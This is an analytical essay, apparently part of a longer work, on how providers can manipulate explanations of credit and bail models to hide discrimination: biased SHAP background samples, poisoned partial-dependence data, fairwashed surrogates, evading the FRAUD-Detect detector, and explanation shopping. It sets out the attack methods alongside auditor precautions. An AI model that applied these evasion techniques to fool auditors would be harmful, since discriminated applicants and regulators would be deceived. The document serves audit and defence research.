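Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, defend interventional values on causal grounds. They argue that dropping a feature is an intervention on the model's input, so one should break the feature's correlations with the other features. A serious fault of conditional values is that they can give credit to a feature that the model does not contain. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, trained a linear model to predict mortality without using body mass index as a feature. Conditional values still gave body mass index some of the credit because it correlates with features in the model.

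In the extreme case where postcode always matches race in the bank's data, race and postcode each get a conditional value of 0.25, whether the model uses only race or only postcode. An auditor therefore can't tell from these scores which column the model uses. She couldn't tell from the bank's past decisions either, because both models make the same decision for every real applicant.

Chen and colleagues conclude that the right choice depends on the question. A scientist looking for the genes behind a disease wants scores that are true to the data, while a refused loan applicant wants to know what the bank's model responds to. They tested the second case on a model of loan defaults by changing each applicant's highest-scoring features to the average, one at a time. The predicted risk fell much faster when they ranked the features by interventional values. But their model was a logistic regression,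 which applies the same weights to every input, possible or not. The experiment shows that interventional values give useful advice about such a model, but it can't show that the advice holds for a model with a second branch.

With a two-branch model, a person may be unable to follow the advice, or may follow it and get the same prediction. In the bank example, changing the decoy alone would reverse the refusal, as its high score suggests, but no real applicant can do this because the n features always agree. The COMPAS decoy was an invented column unrelated to race, so a record with a different decoy value can look as ordinary as the original. If the detector classifies the new record as real, the model still decides by race and the prediction stays the same, so a defendant who took the decoy as the reason for his rating would be wrong.

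SHAP therefore described the deployed function accurately, but misled readers who took the description as the reason for a real decision. An auditor needs to know which version of Shapley values she is reading. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) recommends that every paper presenting Shapley values state which version it computed, because the two versions answer different questions and agree only when the features are independent. Conditional values would resist this deception, but computing them requires estimating from data which feature values occur together, and *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) warns that the results may be biased when features are highly correlated. In lending and criminal justice, race and sex often correlate with the other features.

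## Changing the data behind an explanation while the model stays intact

Whoever selects SHAP's background data can change a model's attributions without touching the model. Suppose a bank's score is 3 × man + 0.1 × income, where "man" is 1 for men and 0 for women, and income is in thousands. In a linear model like this, an attribution is the feature's weight times its distance from the background mean, so a woman who earns 30 thousand gets these attributions against three different backgrounds:

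| Share of men in the background | Average income in the background | Attribution of sex | Attribution of income |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 40 thousand | −1.5 | −1.0 |
| 10% | 40 thousand | −0.3 | −1.0 |
| 50% | 60 thousand | −1.5 | −3.0 |

Against the first background, her sex is the main reason for her low score. The bank can make it the second-largest reason by including fewer men, or by keeping the same number of men and choosing richer people. In all three cases, she would score 3 points higher if she were a man.

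An auditor who suspects discrimination can prevent this by explaining women's scores against a background of men only. Every man has the value 1, so sex gets an attribution of 3 × (0 − 1) = −3 whichever men the bank selects. The bank could still make income look more important by selecting richer men. But the attributions add up to the difference between the two groups' average scores, so an auditor who knows those averages would notice that the total had changed.

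This protection fails when the effect of sex depends on another feature. Suppose the bank approves anyone who is a man or has a guarantor, and the auditor compares a refused woman, who has no guarantor, with two approved men. The first man has no guarantor either, so sex gets the whole difference of −1. The second man has a guarantor. He would keep his loan if he lost only the guarantor or if only his sex changed, so the two features split the difference, with −0.5 each.

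If half of all men have a guarantor, the average attribution of sex is −0.75. The bank can reduce it to −0.5 by handing over only the records of men with guarantors. The model outputs 1 for all the men, so comparing outputs cannot reveal the selection. If there were nine alternatives to being a man and the bank selected men who had all nine, the attribution of sex would be only −0.1.

### A sample that passes the auditor's tests

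Laberge and colleagues tested this kind of selection on real data, with an auditor who wants to know why two groups get different outcomes. To show why the auditor needs an explanation, they use generated data about a job that involves heavy lifting. Employers in this data hired 73% of men and 11% of women, based only on height and muscle mass. An auditor who sees only the gap cannot tell whether a model trained on such data uses strength or sex.

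The auditor averages the Shapley values over pairs of people, one from each group, and the averages add up to the gap in outcomes between the groups. She can query the model and has its output for every person in the company's data, sorted by group, but she sees the other features only for the people whose records the company sends her.

The company samples the disadvantaged group honestly and manipulates only the background, which it draws from the favoured group. It gives more weight to people who produce a low score for the protected feature when used as the comparison, while keeping the distribution of outputs close to that of the whole favoured group. The auditor then checks the background outputs with two standard tests. One compares their distribution with that of a random sample she draws herself, and the other compares their average with the average for the whole favoured group.

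Laberge and colleagues ran 46 attacks on neural networks, random forests and boosted trees, with 200 people from each group. The table gives the gap in the model's average output and the median reduction in the size of the protected feature's attribution.

| Data | Records | Protected feature | Gap between groups | Median reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 6,150 | Race | 0.11–0.12 | about 90% |
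| Marketing (customers of a Portuguese bank) | 41,175 | Age 30 to 60, or not | 0.10–0.11 | about 90% |
| Adult Income (US census) | 48,842 | Gender | 0.19–0.20 | about 50% |
| Communities and Crime | 1,994 | At least 90% white, or not | 0.50–0.54 | about 50% |

The results varied between attacks, and Laberge and colleagues acknowledge that luck can affect them. In one attack on the census data, gender went from having the most negative attribution to having the sixth most negative. The percentages do not measure how often an auditor would have cleared the model, because a large attribution may still concern her after it is halved.

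The auditor's tests consistently failed to detect the fraud, partly because the company runs the same tests in advance and discards selections that would fail too often. The tests are also fairly weak. With 200 people on each side, the first test flags a sample only if the shares of people below some output level differ by about 16 percentage points. The auditor has everyone's outputs, so she could lower this threshold to about 11 points by comparing the company's sample with the whole group rather than another 200 people. But even a perfect test of outputs would miss the bank's selection of men with guarantors. To detect that, she would need to know from another source how common guarantors are.

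The attack applies only to interventional Shapley values, and Laberge and colleagues designed it to hide one feature. In the census data, marital status and family relationship can also reveal a person's sex. When the researchers made preliminary attempts to hide all three features, they considerably reduced two of the attributions, but the third stayed about the same or became slightly more negative.

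### Decisions selected to look fair

An auditor who doesn't have the full list of outputs can be wrong even about the size of the gap between groups. *Faking Fairness via Stealthily Biased Sampling* (Fukuchi, Hara and Maehara, 2019) studies a lender that publishes a sample of its decisions as evidence of fairness. In the paper's simulation, incomes are spread evenly from 0 to 1. The lender approves members of one group with incomes above 0.3 and members of the other with incomes above 0.5, so the approval rates are 70% and 50%.

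The lender picks 200 of its 1,000 decisions to publish, aiming for an approval rate of 60% in both groups. The gap in the published sample falls below 0.1. The auditor has the incomes of 200 other applicants, but not the decisions, and knows that income is the only other feature that matters. Her tests still reject the lender's sample about 5% of the time, the same rate as for an honest sample.

The small samples help the lender avoid detection. To make the favoured group's approval rate look like 60%, the lender must present a sample in which 40% of that group earn less than 0.3, when the true share is 30%. With about 100 people from the group in each sample, a difference must reach about 19 percentage points for the test to flag it, so this 10-point gap would usually pass. With 1,000 in each sample, the threshold would be only 6 points, and the auditor would usually catch the lender.

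More data may not help an auditor as much when she does not know which feature to examine. Fukuchi and colleagues found that tests covering several features at once had very little power, so for the COMPAS data, which have eight features, they measured the distance between the published sample and a separate reference set. A carefully selected sample of 2,000 defendants was no further from the reference set than a random sample was. An auditor with the full list of outputs could detect this deception by calculating the gap directly, but Laberge and colleagues' attack works even when she has that list.

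### Altered records

A provider can also edit the background records instead of selecting from them. In *Manipulating SHAP via Adversarial Data Perturbations (Student Abstract)*, Baniecki and Biecek (2022) developed a way to change SHAP values by doing this, and it works with any model. Laberge and colleagues tried this kind of attack on their own data sets. On the census data, it reduced the attribution of gender by at most about 15%, even after 2.5 hours. On the marketing and communities data, the auditor's tests quickly detected it. Editing can produce combinations of values that no real person has, and the model's outputs on those are hard to control. The comparison is somewhat unfair, though, because the editing method was not designed to pass such tests.

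Edited data can also distort a partial dependence plot, which is a curve for the whole model rather than an attribution for one prediction. For each value v of a feature c, the plot shows the model's average output after setting c to v in every record:

$$\mathrm{PD}_c(v)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f\bigl(x_i \text{ with feature } c \text{ set to } v\bigr)$$

Baniecki, Kretowicz and Biecek (2021), in *Fooling Partial Dependence via Data Poisoning*, edited the data behind a partial dependence plot for a model that predicts heart attacks. They left the sex column unchanged and edited three of the other twelve columns. One edited data set gave an average prediction of about 0.5 for both sexes, so the model appeared to ignore sex. Another, meant to make the same model look unfair, moved the average prediction to about 0.7.

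They describe the change in the data as small because the average distance between the original and edited columns was 0.026 and 0.023 in the two cases. But if this average includes the ten unchanged columns, as it seems to, the edited columns moved about four times as far. An auditor who looked at each column separately would have a better chance of noticing the change. Baniecki and colleagues assume that the auditor does not have the original data.

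They also measured how far they could distort the curve for age in different models. By their formula, the typical change in the prediction was about 0.001 for a linear model, 0.02 for a neural network and 0.03 for a single decision tree. For boosted trees, it rose from 0.001 with 10 trees to about 0.02 with 320. The change was small for the linear model because the effect of a feature in such a model does not depend on the other columns, which is also why the −3 for sex was fixed in the bank example. The other changes are modest, so the heart-attack plot for sex seems to be a favourable case for the attacker.

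### Precautions and what they miss

The most direct precaution is for the auditor to draw the background data herself. In Laberge and colleagues' scenario, she could number the people on her list of outputs, pick 200 from each group at random and ask for their records. The company would share no more personal data than before. She could also run the model on each record and check that the output matches her list. This requires the company to fix a complete, numbered list before the audit and the auditor to have the authority to demand particular records.

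Drawing the sample at random stops the bank from choosing which records the auditor sees, but the bank can still edit them. It could add a guarantor to the record of every sampled man who has none. The model's output for him would still be 1, so the edited record would match the list. To catch this, the auditor would have to compare some records with the original applications, which takes time and exposes more personal data. She would also miss anyone the bank left off the list.

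Random samples bring some error, which the auditor can calculate. With M people from each group, the 95% margin is

$$\pm\,1.96\sqrt{\frac{\sigma_0^2+\sigma_1^2}{M}}$$

where σ₀ and σ₁ measure how much the protected feature's average attribution varies from person to person within each group. (The formula that Laberge and colleagues print for this case gives half the margin, apparently by a slip, because their general theorem leads to the one above.) If both are 0.1 and M is 200, the margin is about 0.02. Suppose the true attribution is −0.10. A company that drew a thousand pairs of random samples and kept the best could expect to reach only about −0.07. Large reductions therefore require a biased selection, and one honest draw by the auditor would probably expose them.

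A regulator can also specify the source of the background data in advance, such as all applications the bank decided in the previous year. This would stop the bank from replacing a balanced background with one that is 90% women. It also makes the method less flexible, because a background that suits one question may not suit another, and last year's applicants may differ from this year's. The rule gives little protection if the bank still chooses which of those applications to hand over.

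Even with a fixed background dataset, the bank can still choose how to represent its features. According to *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation* (2025), common choices such as grouping ages into bands or encoding race in a particular way can change SHAP's ranking of features, and a provider can use them to hide discrimination. A regulator would therefore have to specify how features are represented as well as who is in the background dataset.

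Reporting results over many draws protects against a single lucky or hand-picked sample, but only if the draws come from the complete data. Repeated draws from a biased pool all give roughly the same wrong answer. If the bank supplies only men with guarantors, every draw gives sex an attribution of −0.5 when refused women without guarantors are compared with them. The lack of variation would make the result look especially reliable. Repetition also takes computing time, which for exact Shapley values grows exponentially with the number of features, although a faster method exists for tree-based models.

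Having the auditor draw the sample is the best of these precautions because it stops the provider from choosing the people in it, and the other two add little without it. All three still depend on genuine records. Fukuchi and colleagues conclude that audits need some outside body to certify reported results. In their survey, Baniecki and Biecek list data poisoning, the general name for such changes to data, among the attacks that existing defences do not clearly address. Even with unmanipulated background data, a model that treats artificial inputs differently could still distort the explanation.

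An auditor can check for sex discrimination without background data by taking the refused women's records, changing only the entry for sex and querying the model again. In the guarantor example, the model would then approve all of them, whichever men the bank had selected for the background data. The check would miss discrimination through a substitute such as marital status, because the auditor leaves that entry unchanged.

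## Fairwashing with a substitute model

A provider can also leave its model and data unchanged and explain a different model instead. *Fairwashing* (Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues, 2019) describes a company that makes decisions with an unfair model and expects an audit. The company searches for a surrogate that is simple enough to read, agrees with the real model most of the time and treats two groups of people more equally. The paper calls this search rationalisation. The company commits fairwashing when it presents the surrogate as the way it makes decisions while still using the unfair model. The paper measures unfairness as the gap between the two groups' approval rates, so 0.13 means 13 percentage points.

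A company can rationalise a whole model or a single decision. When a group of customers complains, one surrogate has to account for the decisions about all of them. When one customer asks about her own refusal, the surrogate only has to agree with that refusal and look fair among people similar to her, and the company can give the next customer a different surrogate. Some later work uses "fairwashing" more broadly. *Mitigating fairwashing using Two-Source Audits* (2023) applies it to online platforms that manipulate what an auditor sees through the official data interface, and proposes checking that data against a second source.

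### Ten disagreements in a hundred

Suppose 50 men and 50 women apply to a bank, which approves 30 of the men and 20 of the women. The table compares two surrogates that each agree with the bank in 90 of the 100 cases.

| | Bank | Honest surrogate | Fairwashed surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men approved | 30 of 50 | 29 of 50 | 30 of 50 |
| Women approved | 20 of 50 | 21 of 50 | 30 of 50 |
| Gap in approval rates | 20 points | 16 points | 0 points |
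| Fidelity for everyone | | 90% | 90% |
| Fidelity for men | | 90% | 100% |
| Fidelity for women | | 90% | 80% |

The honest surrogate makes five mistakes in each group. It rejects three approved men and accepts two refused men, and it rejects two approved women and accepts three refused women. The fairwashed surrogate copies every decision about men and every approval of a woman, but it also approves ten women whom the bank refused. Refused women have the most reason to complain, and if one of these ten checked the published rule against her own application, she would find that she should have got the loan under that rule. A bank avoids this risk if it explains each refusal separately.

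Fidelity gives the least protection to small groups. If 90 men and 10 women apply, and the bank approves 54 of the men and none of the women, a surrogate that accepts six of the women gives both groups an approval rate of 60%. It hides the complete exclusion of women with a fidelity of 94%. In general, if w is the smaller group's share of the applicants, Δ_B the bank's gap and Δ_I the surrogate's,

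$$1-\text{fidelity}\;\ge\;w\,(\Delta_B-\Delta_I)$$

because the cheapest way to reduce the gap is to change decisions in the smaller group.

### Listing many surrogates and picking one

Aïvodji and colleagues' algorithm, LaundryML, produces surrogates in the form of rule lists. A rule list is a chain of conditions, such as "if income is above 50 thousand, approve; otherwise, if there is a guarantor, approve; otherwise, refuse". The algorithm looks for lists with a low value of

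$$(1-\beta)\,(1-\text{fidelity})+\beta\cdot\text{unfairness}+\lambda K$$

where K is the number of rules, β sets the importance of looking fair, and λ penalises long lists. One list is rarely the best for both fidelity and fairness, so LaundryML finds many. After finding the best list, it removes one of that list's conditions from the search and looks again, and it repeats this with other conditions. The company can then choose from the results by any further criterion, including how convincing a list sounds.

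Aïvodji and colleagues tested this on random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees. They trained one forest to predict income from US census records and another to predict reoffending from the COMPAS data. A separate part of each data set represented the complaining group. For each data set, they generated 50 lists at each of 12 settings, discarded those with more than half the forest's unfairness, and kept the most faithful of the rest.

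| | Adult Income (sex) | COMPAS (race) |
|---|---|---|
| Unfairness of the real model | 0.13 | 0.17 |
| Unfairness of the surrogate | 0.058 | 0.080 |
| Fidelity of the surrogate | 90.8% | 74.8% |
| Importance rank of the protected feature, real model | 2nd | 5th |
| Importance rank of the protected feature, surrogate | last | 13th |

The ranks come from FairML, a tool that queries a model to estimate how much each feature matters. An auditor who ran such a tool on the surrogate would get a correct description of the surrogate, not of the original model.

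The researchers considered only lists that at least halved the unfairness. On the census data, fidelity was still high enough for these lists to be convincing. On COMPAS, the surrogate disagreed with the real model on one defendant in four, and an auditor could reasonably reject it for that reason alone. But the fairness requirement probably accounts for only a small part of these disagreements. By the inequality above, a surrogate free to disagree anywhere could have closed the same part of the gap by changing at most 3.6% of the census decisions and 4.5% of the COMPAS ones. The remaining disagreements are more likely due to the shortness of the lists, and fidelity rose when the researchers allowed longer ones. In further tests on the census data, they also found usable surrogates for three other kinds of model and three other measures of fairness.

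The test on single decisions used 2,634 women who had received the unfavourable prediction from the income model and whose neighbourhoods had a gap above 0.05. A woman's neighbourhood was the tenth of the complaining group most similar to her. With β at 0.9, LaundryML found a list for each woman that gave her the same prediction as the income model and had no gap in her neighbourhood. For each of 285 Black defendants, it found a list with at most half the real model's unfairness.

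These results are less impressive than they sound, because fidelity here only requires matching the decision for one person. A rule that refuses everybody in the neighbourhood agrees with the woman's refusal and has a gap of zero. An approved neighbour would disprove the rule, but a refused applicant seldom knows how the bank treated people like her.

### New applicants, other models and the Rashomon set

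Aïvodji and colleagues noticed in preliminary tests that their surrogates were slightly less faithful for people outside the complaining group. This suggested that an auditor might expose a fairwashed surrogate by trying it on new applicants. In a follow-up, *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing*, four of the same researchers found that fairwashed surrogates can generalise beyond the group they were made for, so the company can keep using one to justify later decisions. They also found that a surrogate fitted to one model's decisions can fairwash a second model whose decisions were not used to make it.

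Neither result is very surprising, because a short rule fitted to hundreds of people can memorise little about them, and models trained for the same task tend to make the same predictions in most cases. But both results make fairwashing harder to detect. The auditor can't rely on new applicants to expose the surrogate. She can't rely on requiring a minimum fidelity either, because the honest and fairwashed surrogates in the bank example both reach 90%.

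The follow-up therefore proposes measuring how much a provider could fairwash. The measure is the range of unfairness across the Rashomon set, which contains all surrogates of a given type whose fidelity is close to the best achievable. In the bank example, each disagreement can change the gap by 2 points, so a surrogate with at least 90% fidelity could show any gap from 0 to 40 points, and one with at least 98% fidelity could show a gap of 16 to 24 points. The real range would be narrower because rule lists and small trees can't produce every pattern of disagreement.

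If the range is wide, the gap in a surrogate is weak evidence about the gap in the bank's decisions. The range measures how much opportunity a provider has to fairwash, but it can't show whether the provider did so, because an honest provider and a dishonest one with the same model would get the same range.

### A prescribed surrogate can also hide the gap

A regulator might try to prevent this by prescribing how to build the surrogate. In *Hacking a surrogate model approach to XAI*, Wilhelm and Zweig (2024) examine one such rule, under which a standard algorithm learns a decision tree from the bank's decisions and the public sees only the tree's first few levels. At each level, the algorithm chooses the question that best separates approved from refused applicants.

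The examples use elves and ogres to avoid real groups. The bank approves only elves with a high salary. In its sample, three of the six elves and two of the four ogres have a high salary. The algorithm puts the salary question first in the tree. If the regulator cuts the tree off there, the tree approves everybody with a high salary. Both groups then have an approval rate of 50%, although the bank refused every ogre. The tree's fidelity is 80%, because its decisions differ from the bank's only for the two ogres with a high salary.

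Wilhelm and Zweig prove that when the features are independent, the tree begins with the condition that the fewest applicants meet and ends with the one that the most meet. A bank can therefore move the species condition down the tree by adding stricter conditions. If 10% of applicants are ogres and there are five conditions including species, the bank can approve almost 59% of all applicants (0.9⁵), refuse every ogre, and still have species come last. This works even if the regulator chooses the sample, because the bank can adapt its conditions to that sample.

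Milder discrimination is easier to hide. Suppose the groups are equally large, and the bank approves everyone with a high salary but, among applicants with a medium salary, only elves. Salary then comes first in the tree as long as at most half of the applicants have a medium salary. Wilhelm and Zweig point out that calculating the approval rate for ogres would expose the crude version, in which no ogres are approved.

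### Comparing fidelity between groups

The honest surrogate in the bank example shows a gap of 16 points when the real one is 20, even though nobody tried to shrink it. Let T be the share of the bank's approved applicants whom a surrogate also approves, and F the share of its refused applicants whom the surrogate approves. If T and F are the same for both groups, then

$$\Delta_I=(T-F)\,\Delta_B$$

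The honest surrogate has T = 0.9 and F = 0.1 in both groups, so its gap is (0.9 − 0.1) × 20 = 16 points. Any surrogate with the same error rates in both groups shrinks the gap unless it makes no errors.

This is the core of a theorem in *Washing The Unwashable*, from which Shamsabadi, Yaghini and colleagues (2022) conclude that nobody can completely eliminate fairwashing while the real model is unfair. That wording is too strong, because a perfect surrogate would show the full gap. A surrogate that makes different errors for different groups could even exaggerate the gap, but they exclude that case by assumption. The theorem does imply that a somewhat smaller gap in the surrogate doesn't prove dishonesty.

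Their detector, FRAUD-Detect, therefore looks for differences in the surrogate's errors between groups. The auditor needs the complainants' data and the decisions they received, and she must be able to query the surrogate, but she does not need access to the real model. She calculates T, F, 1 − T and 1 − F for each group and combines the differences into a single number with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are:

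$$C=\sum_{r} r_0\log\frac{r_0}{r_1}$$

Here r runs over the four rates, and 0 and 1 stand for the two groups. If C exceeds a threshold, the auditor treats the surrogate as fairwashed. For the honest surrogate in the bank example, C is 0. The fairwashed surrogate has T = 1 in both groups, but F is 0 for men and 1/3 for women, so C is about 0.41. The order of the groups matters, because with women as group 0 the formula divides by zero and C is infinite. Shamsabadi and colleagues also got some infinite values in their runs.

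They tested the detector on COMPAS, the census data and the Portuguese bank's marketing data, with four kinds of real model and two kinds of surrogate. C generally rose as the fairwashing became stronger. In one COMPAS test, where a decision tree stood in for a random forest, halving the surrogate's gap quadrupled C.

The averages in their appendix are less encouraging. These are the values for logistic regression surrogates of one kind of model, AdaBoost, over ten random splits of the data:

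| Data | C at 5% fairwashing | C at 50% fairwashing |
|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 0.101 ± 0.029 | 0.164 ± 0.075 |
| Adult Income | 0.132 ± 0.069 | 0.170 ± 0.117 |
| Bank marketing | 0.033 ± 0.018 | 0.036 ± 0.022 |

On the marketing data, weak and strong fairwashing are nearly indistinguishable. On the other two data sets, the average rises from weak to strong fairwashing, but the values vary enough between splits that many individual cases overlap. The values also differ so much between data sets that no single threshold would work for all of them. An auditor would have to train honest surrogates on the same decisions to learn which values of C are normal for them.

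Shamsabadi and colleagues also considered an informed provider, who knows about the detector and looks for the fairest surrogate that stays below the detector's threshold. On COMPAS, the AdaBoost model had a gap of 0.214. With a threshold of 0.2, the provider could present a faithful surrogate with no gap and escape detection. With a threshold of 0.1, the smallest possible gap was 0.107. They conclude that the detector is robust to an informed provider.

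That conclusion depends on the stricter threshold of 0.1. According to the table, surrogates with only 5% fairwashing have an average C of 0.101 in the same setting, so an auditor who used this threshold would accuse roughly half of the providers who had hardly altered anything. The informed provider could still hide half of its gap. On the census data, the researchers' search did not find the best evasive surrogate, so a provider might do better there than their results suggest. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) describes the method more cautiously, noting that large differences in fidelity can suggest fairwashing but that any imperfect surrogate will show some difference.

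FRAUD-Detect can also miss a surrogate that gives every applicant the same decision. Suppose equal numbers of men and women apply to a bank, which approves 95% of the men and 85% of the women. The rule "approve everybody" has a fidelity of 90% and no gap between the groups. T and F are both 1 in each group, so C is 0 and the detector would not flag it. A human reader would probably notice that the rule explains nothing.

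The auditor has the decisions and knows who belongs to which group, so she can run an outcome test and calculate the bank's gap without a surrogate. FRAUD-Detect adds evidence about whether somebody distorted the explanation on purpose, which could matter for a penalty. Both methods need a reasonably representative sample. In the experiments, the complainants were a random 16.5% of each data set, but people who complain about a bank are mostly people it has refused.

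### Whether misleading surrogates win trust

A surrogate can also mislead while reproducing every decision. Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019), in *How do I fool you?*, prove this for a case like the earlier postcode and race example, where an acceptable feature always matches a prohibited one. A surrogate that uses only postcode then has perfect fidelity to a model that uses only race. The surrogate reproduces the gap between groups but hides that the model's decisions are based on race. FRAUD-Detect can't detect this because the surrogate makes no errors in either group.

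Lakkaraju and Bastani then tested whether such surrogates make people trust a bad model. They recruited 47 law students with at least some knowledge of bail decisions and asked them which of 37 features a model should use to predict whether a defendant would flee or reoffend. The students unanimously rejected race and gender. They most wanted the model to use previous jail time and failures to appear in court.

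The researchers built a model that used race and gender and ignored the two favoured features. It consisted of readable if-then rules, so they could show it to people directly. It was 83% accurate on records of defendants released on bail. They also built three surrogates of similar fidelity for the model. In the trust study, each of 41 students saw either the model or one surrogate, chosen at random, and said whether they would trust the underlying model enough to deploy it.

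| What the student saw | Race and gender | Jail and court record | Fidelity | Would deploy the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model itself | Yes | No | 100% | 9.1% |
| Surrogate 1 | No | No | 97.3% | 70% |
| Surrogate 2 | Yes | Yes | 98.9% | 10% |
| Surrogate 3 | No | Yes | 98.2% | 88% |

Leaving out race and gender made most of the difference to whether students trusted the model. Surrogate 2, which added the favoured features but kept the prohibited ones, hardly increased trust, and the students' written reasons also mostly concerned race and gender. The researchers had warned the students that the explanations showed only correlations, not causes, but most of those who saw Surrogate 1 or 3 still trusted the model.

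Lakkaraju and Bastani report that the third surrogate made students 9.8 times as likely to trust the model. The percentages imply only about eight to eleven people per group, so that ratio is very imprecise. If one more student who saw the model itself had trusted it, the ratio would have been about five. Still, roughly one in eleven of those students trusted the model, compared with eight in nine of those who saw the surrogate, and that difference is much too large to be due to chance. The students were not auditors, and they had to judge the model from a single page of rules, without checking any decisions or questioning anyone.

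In a follow-up, six other students from the same pool could request further explanations, for example of how the model treated defendants of different races. Only one trusted the model. This suggests letting people ask their own questions helps, although with six people the true share who would trust the model could be anywhere from almost none to more than 60%. The students also got their answers from a tool that wasn't designed to mislead them, which a bank's customers may not have.

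## Explanation shopping: choosing among explanations that are each correct

A bank can hide discrimination without a surrogate, because a single decision often has several correct explanations. Suppose a bank scores applicants by income minus debt, in thousands, adds 8 points for men, and approves everyone who reaches 30. A woman who earns 34 thousand and owes 10 thousand scores 24, so the bank refuses her. It can explain this with a counterfactual explanation, which describes a change to the input that would have changed the decision. Three of these are correct:

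| Change | New score |
|---|---|
| She earns 40 thousand instead of 34 | 30 |
| She owes 4 thousand instead of 10 | 30 |
| She is a man | 32 |

The bank sends her the first explanation. It is true, and if she gets the raise and applies again, the bank will approve her. But she doesn't learn that a man with her income and debt would have got the loan today. A fair bank that requires 30 points from everybody and adds none for men could send her the same letter.

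This is explanation shopping, which means choosing the explanation that suits the provider from several that are each correctly computed. The bank explains its real model, unlike a company that presents a fairwashed surrogate. An auditor who repeated the bank's calculation would get the same result, so the bank misleads the woman only by what it leaves out.

The bank could leave her sex out of the explanation because another change was enough to get her the loan. If it refused every woman, any correct counterfactual would have to include sex. Explanation shopping can therefore hide a penalty of a few points more easily than outright exclusion.

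### What a provider can vary

Goethals, Martens and Evgeniou (2023), in *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI*, describe how a provider can switch methods, change a method's settings or exploit its randomness. Besides the method and the baseline or background data, a bank could vary any of these:

- **The width of LIME's neighbourhood.** For Anna, whose score was the larger of income and savings, a very narrow neighbourhood gives income all the credit, and a wide one splits it about equally.
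- **The random seed.** LIME draws its altered copies at random, so its scores vary between runs. If sex is among the top three features in 90% of runs, a bank that keeps rerunning LIME needs ten runs on average to get a list without it.
- **The counterfactual.** DiCE, a widely used program, returns several at once. It also lets the user list the features it may change, and if the bank takes sex off the list, no explanation will ever mention it.
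- **The model itself**, if several are about equally accurate.

A provider has more room to choose among counterfactuals than among attributions, because a counterfactual mentions only a few features. *Disagreement amongst counterfactual explanations* (Brughmans, Melis and Martens, 2024) compared ten counterfactual methods on 40 data sets. In the US census data, the model predicted that one woman would earn less than $50,000. One method reversed the prediction by changing only her capital gains. Another reversed it by changing her record to that of a 39-year-old man with a master's degree, listed as both never married and a wife.

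For random forests, an average of 99.6% of the features were missing from at least one of the ten explanations a person could get. A high figure is expected, because a counterfactual that changes two of fourteen features leaves out the other twelve. The average also includes features that hardly matter to the model, so it doesn't measure how often a provider could leave out the feature that mattered most.

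*X-Hacking* (Sharma, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2024) compares choosing a model for its explanation to p-hacking, in which a researcher tries many analyses and reports only those with a statistically significant result. On each of 23 data sets, the researchers trained a standard random forest and noted which feature had the highest average SHAP score. They then had an automated tool try other models for an hour, and looked for more accurate ones in which that feature had dropped out of the top three. They found none for about a third of the data sets, but for a similar share almost every more accurate model qualified. A targeted search took six minutes on average to find such a model where one existed. Data sets were more vulnerable when their features repeated much of the same information.

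Choosing a model differs from the other kinds of shopping because it can change the decisions. If the bank picks a model with a low score for sex and uses it, sex may matter less to the decisions, or the model may get the same information from other columns. The practice is more clearly deceptive when an analyst uses the chosen model to make a claim about the world, such as that a drug has no side effects, and doesn't mention the equally good models that support the opposite conclusion.

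### The argument that nobody can contest such explanations

Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, turn this freedom into a general argument:

1. The provider and the recipient of an explanation have opposed interests.
2. A complex model's decision has no unique correct explanation.
3. The provider makes the choices that determine which explanation the recipient gets.
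4. The provider can therefore choose an explanation that suits it, and nobody can show that another would have been more correct.

Their experiments mainly support the second premise. They used four methods to explain an income model's prediction for one person. SHAP gave age a large score, while a counterfactual-based method gave the largest score to capital gains. On the German Credit data, they found more than 100 counterfactuals for each applicant. For a typical applicant, fewer than half of the counterfactuals that worked for a boosted-tree model also worked for logistic regression, although the two models had similar accuracies of 76% and 74%. On a set of diabetes records, a linear model and a random forest agreed on 94% of predictions, but their SHAP explanations could differ considerably even for a patient who received the same prediction from both.

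These are mostly individual examples. Bordt and colleagues also print the first few cases from each test set, which shows that the disagreements are not isolated, but they don't count how often the main reasons change. Brughmans and colleagues cite two earlier studies that measured disagreement between attribution methods. In one, the methods shared 79% to 100% of their top five features on tabular data. In the other, which used text, the rank correlations were only 0.19 to 0.27. A provider's freedom to choose among explanations therefore depends a good deal on the data and on whether the reader cares about the exact order of the features.

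The first premise is plausible for an applicant who suspects discrimination, but less so for one who wants advice. A bank profits from customers who pay off their debts and come back, so it has some reason to tell them truthfully how much debt is too much. Bordt and colleagues count medical diagnosis as largely cooperative, because the company and the doctors both want a system that works. Goethals and colleagues note that a hospital might still prefer explanations that favour expensive treatments, while an insurer might prefer ones that favour cheap treatments. Whether interests conflict seems to depend more on the particular question than on the industry.

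The second premise holds for the question of how much each feature contributed, which is vague enough to have several reasonable answers, but it doesn't hold for every question. For a given model, there is only one correct answer to whether the bank would have approved the woman if its form had listed her as a man, however much SHAP and LIME disagree. Bordt and colleagues partly accept this, since they recommend that an examiner query the model directly. They admit that the examiner's tests may resemble explanation methods, but think it matters that the examiner designs them rather than the provider.

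A regulator could change the arrangement described in the third premise by prescribing the method and its settings. Bordt and colleagues reply that the provider would still choose the model, and that an examiner could hardly object to an accurate model just because she would have preferred another. The X-hacking results support them on some data sets, but on about a third of the data sets tested, an hour's search found no model that would have served the provider's purpose.

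The conclusion is therefore right about the explanation but not about the decision. The refused woman cannot contest the bank's letter, because it is true, but she can contest the refusal if somebody changes the entry for her sex and runs the model again. Bordt and colleagues add that an examiner must be able to query the model even to check whether an explanation matches it, and an examiner who can do that no longer needs the explanation. Their argument is convincing for an examiner testing for discrimination, but it doesn't help an applicant who has only the letter.

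### What a provider could gain

According to Goethals and colleagues, a provider may choose an explanation to avoid blame, promote its beliefs or make money, as well as to hide discrimination. After a crash, a car manufacturer could choose an explanation that points to human error instead of a design flaw. A recruiter could tell an applicant that knowing Python would have got her an interview, and show her an advertisement for a Python course beside that explanation.

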